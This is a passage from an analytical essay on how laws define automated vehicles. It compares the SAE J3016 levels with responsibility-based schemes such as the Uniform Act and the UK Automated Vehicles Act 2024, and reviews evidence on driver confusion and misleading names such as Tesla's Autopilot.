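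Farrah's testimony shows why the level numbers help. He describes an autonomous vehicle as one that performs the whole driving task without expecting a human to supervise. Read literally, that includes Level 3. Elsewhere he limits the term to Levels 4 and 5, and without the numbers a senator could not have told which he meant.

### Federal policy since 1995

Farrah was asking Congress to do what Congress had long told federal agencies to do. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, agencies must use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules. Agencies must also consult these private bodies and join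 their work when that serves the public interest.

OMB gives the details in Circular A-119, which is older than the Act. It revised the circular in 1998 to put the Act into effect, and again in 2016. The circular defines a consensus body as one with open participation, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal. Under the circular, a standard can include classifications and definitions of terms, so the policy can cover a document like J3016, even though J3016 sets no performance requirement.

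OMB gives mostly economic reasons. The government saves the cost of writing its own standards. Companies that already follow a private standard do not have to meet a different official one, which lowers their costs and the prices the government pays. OMB also expects common standards to help American firms grow and compete, and generally prefers to rely on the private sector for what the government needs.

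The policy is narrower than people sometimes suggest. An agency still decides whether to regulate, and it can reject a private standard that does not meet its needs. The federal transport department acted in line with the policy in 2016 when it replaced the road safety agency's own scale with SAE's. Neither the Act nor the circular binds state legislatures, so Nevada's legislators did not have to follow the policy.

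### Mueller and Yoo's "second-best"

Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, extend the case for private standards to AI in general. They defend such standards as a "second-best" choice, meaning the best of the flawed options that actually exist. They follow the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable one. An ideal system, or "first-best" in economists' language, would answer to voters, draw on real expertise, give firms specific instructions, change quickly and cost little to enforce. Mueller and Yoo think no institution can do all of this, because the goals conflict. Democratic procedure takes time, for example, and detailed instructions go out of date.

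Mueller and Yoo compare private standards with conventional regulation in four areas, starting with governance architecture, meaning who decides and how. Firms can ignore a bad voluntary standard, so standards have to compete for users. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. By contrast, the US government chose a design itself in the 1990s: the Clipper Chip, an encryption system that gave police a way to decrypt communications. Researchers found serious flaws, few people used it, and the government soon abandoned it. Standards bodies also compete with each other. Tim Berners-Lee grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and helped found a separate consortium for the web.

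On participation, Mueller and Yoo argue that the people who build AI understand it better than regulators can. Agencies struggle to hire such people when companies offer some new PhDs as much as $800,000 a year. Mueller and Yoo also want civil society groups on the committees, since a standard for measuring bias involves a judgement about how much discrimination to accept. On industry capture, they respond that regulators face the same risk and that open procedures can reduce it.

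The best evidence against legislators comes under Mueller and Yoo's third heading, agility. European officials spent more than a year on a draft AI law that assumed each system would have a particular use, then had to rework it when ChatGPT came out. But private bodies can also move too early. Mueller and Yoo recall that in the 1980s ISO planned a complete design for computer networks, with support from many governments, and lost to internet protocols that engineers had already tested in use.

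The argument from scale is that a private standard, unlike a statute, can cross borders, so a firm can build one system to a common specification instead of a version for each country. Mueller and Yoo admit that this advantage matters less for AI than for the internet, which needs common protocols to function.

Much of their evidence comes from networking, where a firm benefits immediately from using the same standard as everyone else. They concede that other standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, may only cost a firm money, and they rely on lawsuits, bad publicity and the threat of regulation to make firms adopt them. Shared definitions start out more like networking standards such as Wi-Fi, because everyone benefits from being understood. But once a law attaches duties to Level 3, a company has a reason to care whether its system counts as Level 3.

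### What common terms would save

Nevada and Texas define "automated driving system" differently, which complicates selling the same car in both states. Suppose a manufacturer sells a car with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. Nevada uses SAE's meaning, so the feature is an automated driving system and the car is an autonomous vehicle. Texas reserves the term for systems that also handle their own fallback, so the feature does not qualify there. The manufacturer needs separate legal advice, and possibly separate wording in its filings and manuals, for identical cars.

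If Texas had cited J3016 and limited its rules to Levels 4 and 5, the manufacturer could classify the feature once and use that classification to check the rules in each state. The car would still fall under Nevada's special rules but not those of Texas. Common definitions make it easier to find out which rules apply, but they do not make the rules the same across states.

The industry's case tends to treat these two things as one. Farrah asks for uniform national rules on vehicle design, and Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026), given for Waymo at the same hearing, refers to "the critical role of federal leadership". Yet Farrah also reports that 26 states have deployment laws, many of which follow common themes, and he doesn't estimate what differing definitions cost. Shared definitions would probably save money, but on this evidence the saving could be fairly small compared with the cost of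 meeting different permit, insurance and reporting rules.

Smith supports a common vocabulary but opposes having Congress override the states, which is the usual route to common rules. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) argued that an override could bring years of litigation over what the new federal wording meant. He said some companies like California for its certainty and others like Texas for its flexibility, and Waymo has operated in both.

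A single national law can still leave courts with decades of work. *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026), a set of written replies to senators, gives the example of the main federal vehicle safety law, which Congress passed in 1966. Its wording on state powers looks simple, but the Supreme Court later stopped one crash victim from winning a claim over a missing airbag and allowed another to win over a missing shoulder belt. In both cases the federal standard had given the carmaker a choice of equipment.

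### When the definition becomes compulsory

Mueller and Yoo's case depends heavily on firms being free to reject a standard, because competition eliminates bad standards only if users can abandon them. They object to binding specifications because firms must follow them "regardless of any shortcomings" until a regulator updates them. That objection applies to Nevada's statute. A manufacturer that dislikes SAE's line between Levels 3 and 4 cannot choose another scale, and a better taxonomy from a rival body would have no legal effect.

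Adoption into law also weakens the argument from agility. SAE can revise J3016 whenever it likes, but a law tied to an old edition does not change with it. The arguments from expertise and scale hold up better. The text still contains the committee's knowledge after a legislature adopts it, and a legal requirement can spread the same terms faster than the market would, provided that everyone adopts the same edition.

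Mueller and Yoo's argument only partly supports enacting J3016. They would have the government enforce companies' commitments and retain the threat of regulation. They also expect courts to treat compliance with a standard as some, but not conclusive, evidence that a firm acted reasonably. They compare voluntary standards with government regulation and mostly leave aside mixed arrangements, such as a statute that borrows private definitions.

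Mueller and Yoo worry that binding specifications freeze technology. Defenders of compulsory definitions can answer that these don't dictate design, since a company in Nevada can build whatever system it wants and need only classify it correctly. That is right, but the argument is weaker where the automation level decides whether a car needs a person in it, because a company may then design the car around the definition.

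Their better answer is that a law about automated vehicles has to define them somehow, and a definition that legislators write themselves is just as compulsory and may be just as hard to amend. Mueller and Yoo argue similarly that detailed specifications for AI will come from somewhere, so the question is who writes them. Legislators can also borrow selectively, as the Uniform Act does.

"Driver" is one of the words they might want to change. In J3016 a driver is a human being, but at the 2026 hearing Smith told senators that automated vehicles do have drivers, and that "those drivers are the companies developing and deploying them". He uses the engineers' name for the system but gives "driver" a separate legal meaning to establish who is responsible for it.

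## The case for legal definitions built on responsibility

Smith calls companies the drivers of automated vehicles because the law needs somebody to fine, sue or prosecute. The SAE levels describe what a system does and what its maker expects of whoever is in the car, without identifying whom the law should hold responsible. Critics of J3016 mostly accept that engineers find the levels useful, but they think a law should define its terms by who is responsible when something goes wrong.

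Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes the SAE J3016 levels but has read the document closely. In *SAE J3016 User Guide*, a blog post announcing his guide to the text, he complains that people often misdescribe J3016 and asks them to take it as written, not as they would like it to be. He objects to its use outside engineering, and in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021) he advises against using the levels with "consumers, legislators, and non-engineers".

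### Ranking, sleep and safety

The simplest complaint is that levels numbered 0 to 5 look like a ranking. EE Times' *We Really Need to Talk About Mode Confusion* (2022) describes technology suppliers racing to announce Level 5, then Level 4, then Level 3, although the levels "tell us nothing about the journey to safer roads".

SAE International denies that its level numbers rank anything, but concedes that it simplified. Who does the driving is separate from the conditions in which the system works, and J3016 "collapses these two axes" into one set of levels. SAE therefore tells engineers to state a feature's operational design domain along with its level. A legislator who cites only the level leaves out the conditions in which the feature works.

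Another objection is that a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user under clause 8.2 of J3016, so the car formally has a human backup but in fact has none. SAE answers that a role depends on what a person is expected to do under the system's design, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Lawyers should find this familiar, since a night watchman who sleeps on duty is still the watchman, which is why his employer can discipline him.

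The reply is sound, but it could mislead a legislative drafter. SAE defines a fallback-ready user as someone who "is receptive" to requests to take over, and the explanation about sleep comes 14 pages later. If a state copied the definition without the explanation, a defence lawyer could argue that a sleeping person had no role.

Koopman's main concern is safety. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), he argues that a car at either level might be safe, but probably isn't if it does only the minimum J3016 describes. For example, SAE mentions monitoring the user to counter over-reliance, mainly at Levels 2 and 3, but no level requires it. SAE replies that it never claimed to judge safety, and Koopman agrees. The mistake is to treat a level as a safety certificate, and a legislature can avoid it by writing separate safety duties.

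### Roles without duties

Critics who care about liability object mainly that SAE's roles are technical and not legal, as SAE admits. Under J3016, the Level 2 driver's job is to supervise, but a court may still have to decide whether it was reasonable to give anyone that job.

*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) begins with the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla denied responsibility, saying that Huang knew its Autopilot feature was imperfect and that the crash could have happened only if he was not watching the road.

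Canellas and Haga, who had studied how people work with automation in aviation and the military, thought such crashes were predictable. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road, judge whether the system should be on, and take over immediately when it fails. Researchers in their field call this "leftover allocation" because engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person. Studies going back to 1951 had found that people cannot monitor a machine well for long periods. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to a member of a two-person team who never sees the instructions, may have to finish the work without warning, and takes all the blame if the work goes wrong.

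Canellas and Haga base their legal argument on this history. A designer can be liable if, at the time of the accident, scientists knew of a systematic link between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer did not take. On this view, a driver can fail in the role J3016 describes while the manufacturer is also at fault for relying on that role. Canellas and Haga want regulators to ask how person and machine will work together, instead of "who does what". They cite Tom Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978 and later said he never meant it as a prescription for design.

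SAE can reply that J3016 only records how the manufacturer chose to divide the work. That is a fair defence of the committee, but it helps a legislature less, because a statute that starts at Level 3 gives that division legal consequences. Canellas and Haga pointed out that Level 2 was the highest level many states allowed without formal regulation. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the special rules by keeping a human supervisor, even one who was likely to supervise badly.

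Their own argument also shows that the SAE levels need not decide liability, because a court can apply the test of foreseeable harm to a Level 2 car without replacing J3016. The risk is greater where a statute or judge treats SAE's description of the driver's role as the driver's legal duty.

### The "Level 2 Loophole"

Michael Brooks, executive director of the US consumer group Center for Auto Safety, made a similar complaint to Congress in January 2026. He objected to the SELF DRIVE draft partly because its safety duties began at Level 3. He said this would "federalize the Level 2 Loophole", which he blamed for letting Tesla and others sell partially automated cars without adequate checks on drivers' attention or on where the features work.

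Brooks argued that Levels 2 and 3 share the most important feature, which is that a human must be able to take over completely within seconds. He also testified that Level 2 vehicles had been involved in significantly more US deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. Far more cars have Level 2 features than Level 3 ones, so this count cannot show which is more dangerous per mile. It does show that a law starting at Level 3 would exclude the vehicles involved in most of these deaths and injuries.

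Congress could meet much of this objection and keep the levels by setting the threshold at Level 2. Brooks supported the AV Safety Data Act, a separate bill that would collect data on crashes and other incidents from Level 2 upwards. His evidence is therefore stronger against a threshold above Level 2 than against SAE's categories.

### Koopman's categories

Koopman proposes sorting vehicles by the job they leave to the person. His 2021 guide had five categories, which he described as a complement to J3016's levels in public discussion. EE Times reported in April 2022 that he had recently proposed four, which the magazine presented as a replacement for J3016.

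In *driver assistance*, a licensed human drives and the vehicle helps, for example with anti-lock brakes or cruise control. The driver always controls the steering, the speed or both, and is liable as in an ordinary car.

In *supervised automation*, the vehicle steers and controls its speed while a licensed driver watches the road. The driver is responsible for safety unless the vehicle does something so dangerous that a reasonable person could not have intervened. This exception, which J3016 lacks, could matter a good deal to a driver in a crash like Huang's.

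In *autonomous operation*, the vehicle is responsible for driving safely and there is no human driver to blame. The 2021 guide split this into vehicles that needed nobody and vehicles that did all the driving but still needed a "captain of the ship" to buckle in the children, secure the cargo and deal with the aftermath of a crash. The captain was responsible for those tasks but not for driving errors.

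*Vehicle testing* covers immature technology supervised by a specially trained safety driver. The organisation running the test is responsible for safety, including selecting and training the driver. J3016 has no equivalent, because SAE classifies a prototype by the level its maker intends for the finished product.

These categories would change who is legally responsible for some features. Koopman thinks ordinary drivers can safely supervise only motorway-style lane-keeping and speed control. If a car can also turn at intersections, he would probably treat it as a test vehicle. The developer of a Level 2 feature that drives through a city would then be responsible for safety, whereas the developer now says the owner is responsible.

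Koopman and SAE also disagree about Level 3. Koopman classes it as supervision, which requires the user to watch the road, because J3016 expects the user to react to some failures without any warning from the system. SAE does not count noticing such a failure as monitoring, so it would allow a person to read messages in a traffic jam, while Koopman's scheme would treat that as neglect of duty. A legislature that adopted his categories would have to state explicitly whether Level 3 users must watch the road.

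### A company as the legal driver

The Uniform Act keeps much of SAE's vocabulary but adds a legal driver. A company that wants this role declares itself an *automated-driving provider* to the state's motor vehicle agency. To qualify, it must have participated substantially in developing an automated driving system, submitted a safety self-assessment or similar report to NHTSA, or registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer. It also states under penalty of perjury that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities and that sufficient evidence shows its vehicles can obey the rules of the road.

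The provider then designates the vehicles it will answer for. An owner cannot register an automated vehicle without this designation, and so cannot use it on public roads. The Uniform Law Commission expected this to make companies volunteer, since few people would buy a car they could not use.

While the system is driving, the provider is the car's "exclusive driver", even if a private individual owns the car and is sitting in it. If the car speeds, the provider should get the ticket. Beforehand, the provider only has to take reasonable steps to comply with the traffic rules, so it may design a car that can cross a double yellow line for safety. But it is responsible for any violation that occurs.

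The Act settles who the driver is under traffic law, but not who pays for injuries. It preserves remedies under other laws, and registering a vehicle creates no presumption that it is safe. An injured cyclist would still sue under the state's ordinary rules on negligence and defective products.

### The UK's self-driving test

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a government minister decides whether a vehicle counts as self-driving. To qualify, a vehicle must have been designed or adapted with the intention that a feature will let it travel "autonomously", and it must be able to do so "safely and legally".

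A vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". This excludes Level 2 without citing a level number. The Secretary of State, a government minister, judges the vehicle for particular places and circumstances, so the same car could pass for motorways but fail for towns.

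The second part of the test has no counterpart in J3016. A vehicle travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Secretary of State must publish principles for judging safety, designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without such vehicles.

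Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If the vehicle commits an infraction, the Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the entity's agreement. The entity answers to a regulator for the vehicle's fitness to drive itself but, unlike a provider under the Uniform Act, does not become the driver.

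The authorisation also states whether each feature needs a *user-in-charge*, a person in a position to drive who is not driving. Part 2 of the Act protects this person from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the government can license an operator to detect and respond to problems.

The user-in-charge resembles Koopman's captain of the ship. An early proposal by the Law Commission of England and Wales gave this person duties over roadworthiness, child restraints and conduct after a crash. The Uniform Law Commission called the approach "thoughtful", but worried that it would blur the division between a human driver and a company acting as the driver.

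The Act's rules on taking over are stricter than SAE's definition of Level 3. The car's request that the user take control is a "transition demand", which starts a "transition period". If a feature must be able to issue these demands, the Secretary of State must set requirements that make the period long enough, as far as is reasonably practicable, for the user to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during the period, give another alert when it ends, and deal safely with a user who never responds. Under J3016, a Level 3 car may have a strategy for stopping if the user doesn't respond, but SAE treats this as outside the taxonomy.

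Finally, section 78 lets the Secretary of State reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles. SAE can only discourage words such as "self-driving", which it lists as deprecated. In Britain a company could lose the right to use a reserved term for a vehicle if the government suspended the vehicle's authorisation.

### How far the UK Act is in force

Most of this scheme is not yet in force. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024, but only Part 7, on general matters such as making regulations, took effect that day. Ministers bring the rest into force in stages. As of 12 June 2026, none of Part 1, which contains the self-driving test and the authorisation system, had a start date.

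Some smaller parts of the Automated Vehicles Act are already in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that, since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has also covered self-driving equipment and its software. Section 78 took effect on the same day, but only to let ministers make regulations under it. The UK government's *The Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026) is a draft of those regulations, with the dates left blank.

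Permits for automated passenger services, such as driverless taxis, are further along. Most of Part 5, which governs them, took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on that part. A permit can last up to five years, but the tracker's entry on the permit regulations gives about 12 to 18 months for the first pilots. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, October 2026) discusses criteria for consenting to such services, including road danger, accessibility and how the vehicles interact with emergency services.

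Under section 2, the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement of safety principles. The statement was still a draft on 10 September 2026, when ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported it as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Until Parliament approves a final version, no car in Britain can have a user-in-charge in the Act's sense.

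### One late takeover request

Suppose a man is reading in the driver's seat while a Level 3 traffic-jam feature drives his car on a motorway. The system detects a crash scene too late and prompts him to take over two seconds before the car reaches a stationary lorry. He looks up, but the car hits the lorry before he touches the wheel.

A state might use SAE's definition to decide which cars its law covers and otherwise rely on its ordinary traffic code. The feature would still be Level 3, because one bad performance does not change its level. The man was a fallback-ready user and had not yet become the driver. Under J3016, the system is expected to give him enough time to take over and to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. It failed to do so, but J3016 attaches no legal consequence to that failure.

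The police would have to turn to the state's general definition of a driver. The Uniform Law Commission observes that such definitions tend to be broad, so an occupant, the owner or the manufacturer might face enforcement action. The police would probably begin with the man in the seat. He could argue that two seconds was too short, and the lorry's owner could sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but a court could not use the level to decide who should win.

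Under the UK scheme, if it were fully in force and the government had authorised the feature, the man would be the user-in-charge. The transition period would still be running and he would not have taken control, so he should be immune from prosecution for how the car was driving. The authorised self-driving entity would have to explain why the warning was so short. The Secretary of State could suspend the authorisation on suspicion alone while investigating.

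Compensation would come under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes that the Act is already in force. Under the Act, the insurer must pay the victim first when a vehicle the government recognises as automated causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

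The outcome can change if the man has more time or reacts differently. The table also includes the Uniform Act, which would clearly have made the provider the driver in the original crash.

| Change to the facts | SAE definition with ordinary traffic law | Uniform Act | UK Act, if fully in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has ample warning, ignores it, and the car crashes after the period for taking over has ended | He neglected his role as fallback; the ordinary law decides whether that was an offence | The provider is still the driver, because no human ended automated operation | He loses his immunity when the transition period ends, but the entity may also be at fault if the car did not deal safely with his silence |
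| He seizes the wheel with a second left and swerves into a motorcyclist | He has become a driver; the ordinary law decides whether he drove badly | A court may treat automated operation as continuing if he acted reasonably to avoid harm the system caused | He has taken control and is no longer the user-in-charge; if he relies on the immunity, he has the burden of proof |

The two responsibility-based laws differ most in how they treat the man who ignores the warning. The Uniform Act is simpler and gives the company more reason to design for inattentive users. The UK scheme puts some of the risk back on a person who had a reasonable chance to respond, which seems fairer to the company but requires somebody to establish exactly when the period for responding ended.

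### What the alternatives leave unclear

Much of the UK scheme depends on decisions ministers have yet to make. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not give a number of seconds for the transition period, and "acceptably safe" will mean little to an engineer until the principles are final. Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* records that the Department for Transport was collecting evidence on the detailed rules until 5 March 2026. Section 51 of the Act could also be hard on ordinary motorists, because it places the burden of proof on a defendant who claims the immunity, although the company is likely to hold the best evidence of what the car was doing.

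The Uniform Act's drafters openly left some difficult handovers to the courts. Their solution also works less well for cars from states without a similar law. Such a car has no automated-driving provider, so the police must again work out which of several people was driving. Koopman's test of what a reasonable driver could have prevented would probably need expert evidence in each serious case.

All of these schemes still require classifying vehicles. Anyone applying the Uniform Act or the UK Act must first decide whether a human is supposed to be monitoring the road, which is also how SAE separates Level 2 from Level 3. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* concludes that, despite the criticism of J3016, proposing a clearly better taxonomy is "far from straightforward".

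The two statutes help Level 2 drivers least. A driver in Huang's position would remain the legal driver under both, because neither the provider's role as driver nor the user-in-charge's immunity applies to a car that a human must supervise. Only Koopman's categories would excuse that driver when no reasonable person could have averted the danger, and no legislature has to follow them.

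## Whether the levels confuse drivers and help misleading marketing

The driver of a Level 2 car stays legally responsible for it, so it matters whether the driver knows what that requires. Critics of J3016 often say that many drivers do not, and they blame the levels. Their complaint mixes three claims: that people misunderstand the SAE levels, that people misunderstand what their cars can do, and that companies exploit the misunderstanding. One can be true without the others. For example, a driver may know she has to watch the road without ever having heard of Level 2, and learning all six levels may not stop a driver from wrongly expecting his car to brake for a deer.

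### What people make of the levels

Bryan Reimer, who studies drivers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the trade publication WardsAuto that engineers created the levels for other engineers, not for consumers. *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, tested how well consumers understood them. In an online survey of 292 people in July 2018, 111 read SAE's names and definitions and 181 read plainer ones that the researchers had written.

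For each category, people chose which of four jobs they would have to do themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They scored a point for each job they correctly ticked or left blank. The average score was 2.77 out of 4, compared with 2 for random guessing.

Plainer wording did better than SAE's wording in two categories, did worse in two and made no clear difference in the other two.

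| SAE level and name | Best-scoring plainer term | Its score out of 4 | Compared with SAE's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Intervention Technology | 3.05 | Worse |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Assisted Driving | 3.52 | Better |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Supervised Driving | 2.65 | No clear difference |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | 2.53 | Better |
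| 4, High Driving Automation | Conditional Self-Driving | 1.62 | Worse |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Driverless | 3.06 | No clear difference |

Some of these comparisons are rough. "Self-Driving Test Vehicle" meant a prototype with a professional supervisor, which is not what SAE means by Level 3, so that term's better score is little help in deciding how to explain Level 3 to an ordinary owner.

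The lowest score is less alarming than it looks. Seppelt and colleagues defined "Conditional Self-Driving" as technology that does all the driving in limited conditions, such as on highways, so presumably the right answer was to tick nothing. People scored below chance because they ticked jobs that the car would do for them, perhaps because they were thinking about the rest of the trip. A driver who makes this mistake will be more attentive than necessary, which is safer than not being attentive enough.

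The result for Level 2 is more worrying, because that is the level at which drivers most need to know that they must still watch the road. Neither wording reliably made this clear. The volunteers came through MIT's websites, and their average age was just over 60, so they may not represent drivers in general.

Seppelt and colleagues suggested replacing the six categories with two, "driving" and "riding", but did not test the idea. SAE's one-page chart already makes much the same distinction, between driving and not driving. Level 3 doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its user is riding until the car signals her to drive.

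The consumer research firm J.D. Power also found in 2022 that public understanding of automated vehicles was low and might be falling, as Hope reported in *Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (2022). Some of the confusion was about the terms for the different levels. So there is decent evidence that people misunderstand the levels. But carmakers mostly sell these features under brand names, and a buyer can own one for years without looking up its level.

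### What the names suggest

*What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring association AAA, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves, which none of them could do. The question grouped several names together, so the result does not show which of them misled people most.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) looked at the systems' names on their own. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone, chosen to represent the whole country. Interviewers named five systems without their makers (Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist) and asked which actions were safe while the system was on. According to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems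 Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*, 48% thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, against 33% for ProPILOT Assist and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist.

All five systems were Level 2, so the level cannot explain why more than twice as many people would let go of the wheel with Autopilot as with Traffic Jam Assist. The name may not explain the whole gap either, because Autopilot was already famous in 2018 and some people were probably answering from what they had read about Teslas.

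The survey also asked drivers in general, few of whom would have owned any of these cars. *California Law Tries To Force Tesla To Rename 'FSD' Product*, an article sceptical of the state's naming rules, accepts that the public and legislators get confused but finds it less clear that Tesla's customers do. Owners have a manual, warnings on the screen and daily practice, but it would take an experiment to find out whether these correct a first impression.

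### One system with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020) ran an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, and reported it in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*. They recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., who had never used a Level 2 system. Everyone drove the same car, a Cadillac with Super Cruise and its logos covered. The researchers randomly assigned each driver to learn about a feature called either "DriveAssist" or "AutonoDrive" through a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road.

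The DriveAssist and AutonoDrive materials contained the same safety information, but the first stressed the system's limits and the driver's duties, while the second stressed what the car could do and how much work it saved. In the DriveAssist video, the driver rests her hands on her lap near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, she puts them behind her head and smiles, and the narrator hurries through the limitations in a flat voice.

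After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. The name made almost no difference to whether they understood this basic role.

The AutonoDrive group expected more of the car. Singer and Jenness described eight possible collisions, including a deer walking towards the lane and a car moving across from the next one. In all eight, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid the crash without help. Super Cruise was not a collision avoidance system and could not take evasive action. The AutonoDrive group was also more likely to believe that the system responded to vehicles behind and beside the car, and more willing to eat, hold a phone or drive faster than usual while using it.

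A driver can know that she has to supervise the car and still misjudge how much supervision it needs. A better explanation of Level 2 would not fix this, because the level describes the driver's role, not how well the car responds to hazards such as a deer in the road.

Practice did not clear up the confusion either, because the drivers concluded too much from a drive without trouble. They spent about 35 minutes on a quiet highway and then answered many of the same questions again. Wherever their answers about controlling the car had changed significantly, they had become more confident in the system, sometimes about things the car could not do. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if the driver had set the speed too high; afterwards, 62% did.

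Two earlier experiments on adaptive cruise control, which Singer and Jenness summarise, suggest that whether experience corrects drivers' mistaken beliefs depends on which limitations they encounter. Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people an accurate, overstated or understated description of a system and had them use it in a simulator over six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate, and the people who had read the overstated version ended up trusting the system least. But when Beggiato and other colleagues followed 15 drivers on real roads for two months, the drivers tended to forget limitations they had never encountered, and rare limitations are often dangerous.

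ITS Digest reported that 42% of drivers in the AutonoDrive group thought afterwards that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% in the DriveAssist group.

Singer and Jenness changed the name and the training together, so their results cannot separate the effect of the name "AutonoDrive" from that of the training. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about names but better evidence about marketing, since companies also choose a product's name, pictures and tone of voice together.

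### Handing back control

Near the end of the outward drive, the Cadillac returned control to the driver without advance warning. Drivers who had received the live demonstration had watched someone else relax in the same car and come to no harm. They found their training the most useful, but they were the least likely to respond promptly. They also spent the most time with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals.

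The problem changes at Level 3, where the user may look away from the road. In a 2018 study, Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave people introductory material designed to raise or lower their trust in a Level 3 system, then had them use it in a German driving simulator. Singer and Jenness report that the group with raised trust looked away from the road more, which Level 3 allows. But that group was also slower to respond when the system handed over control in a critical situation, and more likely to crash.

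A simulated lorry is less frightening than a real one, so the size of the effect on a road is uncertain. But both groups used the same system at the same level, and what they had read beforehand changed how they drove, so a carmaker can classify its Level 3 feature correctly and still oversell it.

A car with both Level 2 and Level 3 features steers itself with either one running, so its driver needs a clear dashboard signal showing which is on. J3016 does not tell carmakers how to provide that signal.

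Most of this research was done before many drivers had used a system that could navigate city streets. The MIT, AAA and Insurance Institute surveys date from 2018, and the Cadillac drives from 2019. Direct replications from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the newest figures on what Tesla buyers believed come from litigation.

### "Level 2+"

SAE does not allow fractional levels, but carmakers and their suppliers advertise "Level 2+". They generally mean a system that does more than stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, for example by driving hands-free or following a route through junctions, while a human still supervises. The label has no agreed definition, so two companies can use it for quite different features that are both Level 2 under J3016.

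The label meets a need, because Level 2 covers a wide range of products. Singer and Jenness pointed out in 2020 that Tesla's Autopilot could change lanes at the press of a button, while Super Cruise left lane changes to the driver. Super Cruise used a camera to check where the driver was looking, and Autopilot checked for occasional pressure on the steering wheel. A buyer who learned only that both were Level 2 would not have known about these differences.

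In 2024 Philip Koopman proposed a fixed definition of "Level 2+" as a Level 2 feature that can also change the car's path at intersections or interchanges. Regulators would treat it like Level 3. The proposal follows from his earlier limit on what ordinary drivers can safely supervise. The rule would also put regulation where supervision is hardest, and an official could check whether a car turns at intersections by riding in it.

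SAE could fairly object that the levels sort features by who does what, and a "Level 2+" driver has the same role as any other Level 2 driver. The plus sign might also suggest to buyers that they can be slightly less attentive, whereas Koopman argues that they may need to be more attentive. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by adopting his boundary under another name.

### California's case against Tesla

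California conducted the most thorough official examination of whether a company exploited drivers' confusion. In 2019 two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, complained to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the name "Autopilot" promised more than the feature could deliver, since it was only capable of SAE Level 2 (Center for Auto Safety, 2019).

The department began investigating in 2021 and filed a complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). It could act because it licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, and section 11713 of the Vehicle Code bars licence holders from misleading advertising.

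While the case was pending, California legislators added a more specific rule. *CA SB1398* originally referred to "semiautonomous driver assistance", but an amended version appears to have replaced this with SAE's category. The resulting law, *Vehicle Code section 24011.5*, took effect in January 2023. It applies to any "partial driving automation feature", which it defines as Level 2 in the April 2021 edition of J3016. A carmaker may not name or market such a feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous. Anyone who buys a new car with the feature must also receive a notice of what it can and cannot do.

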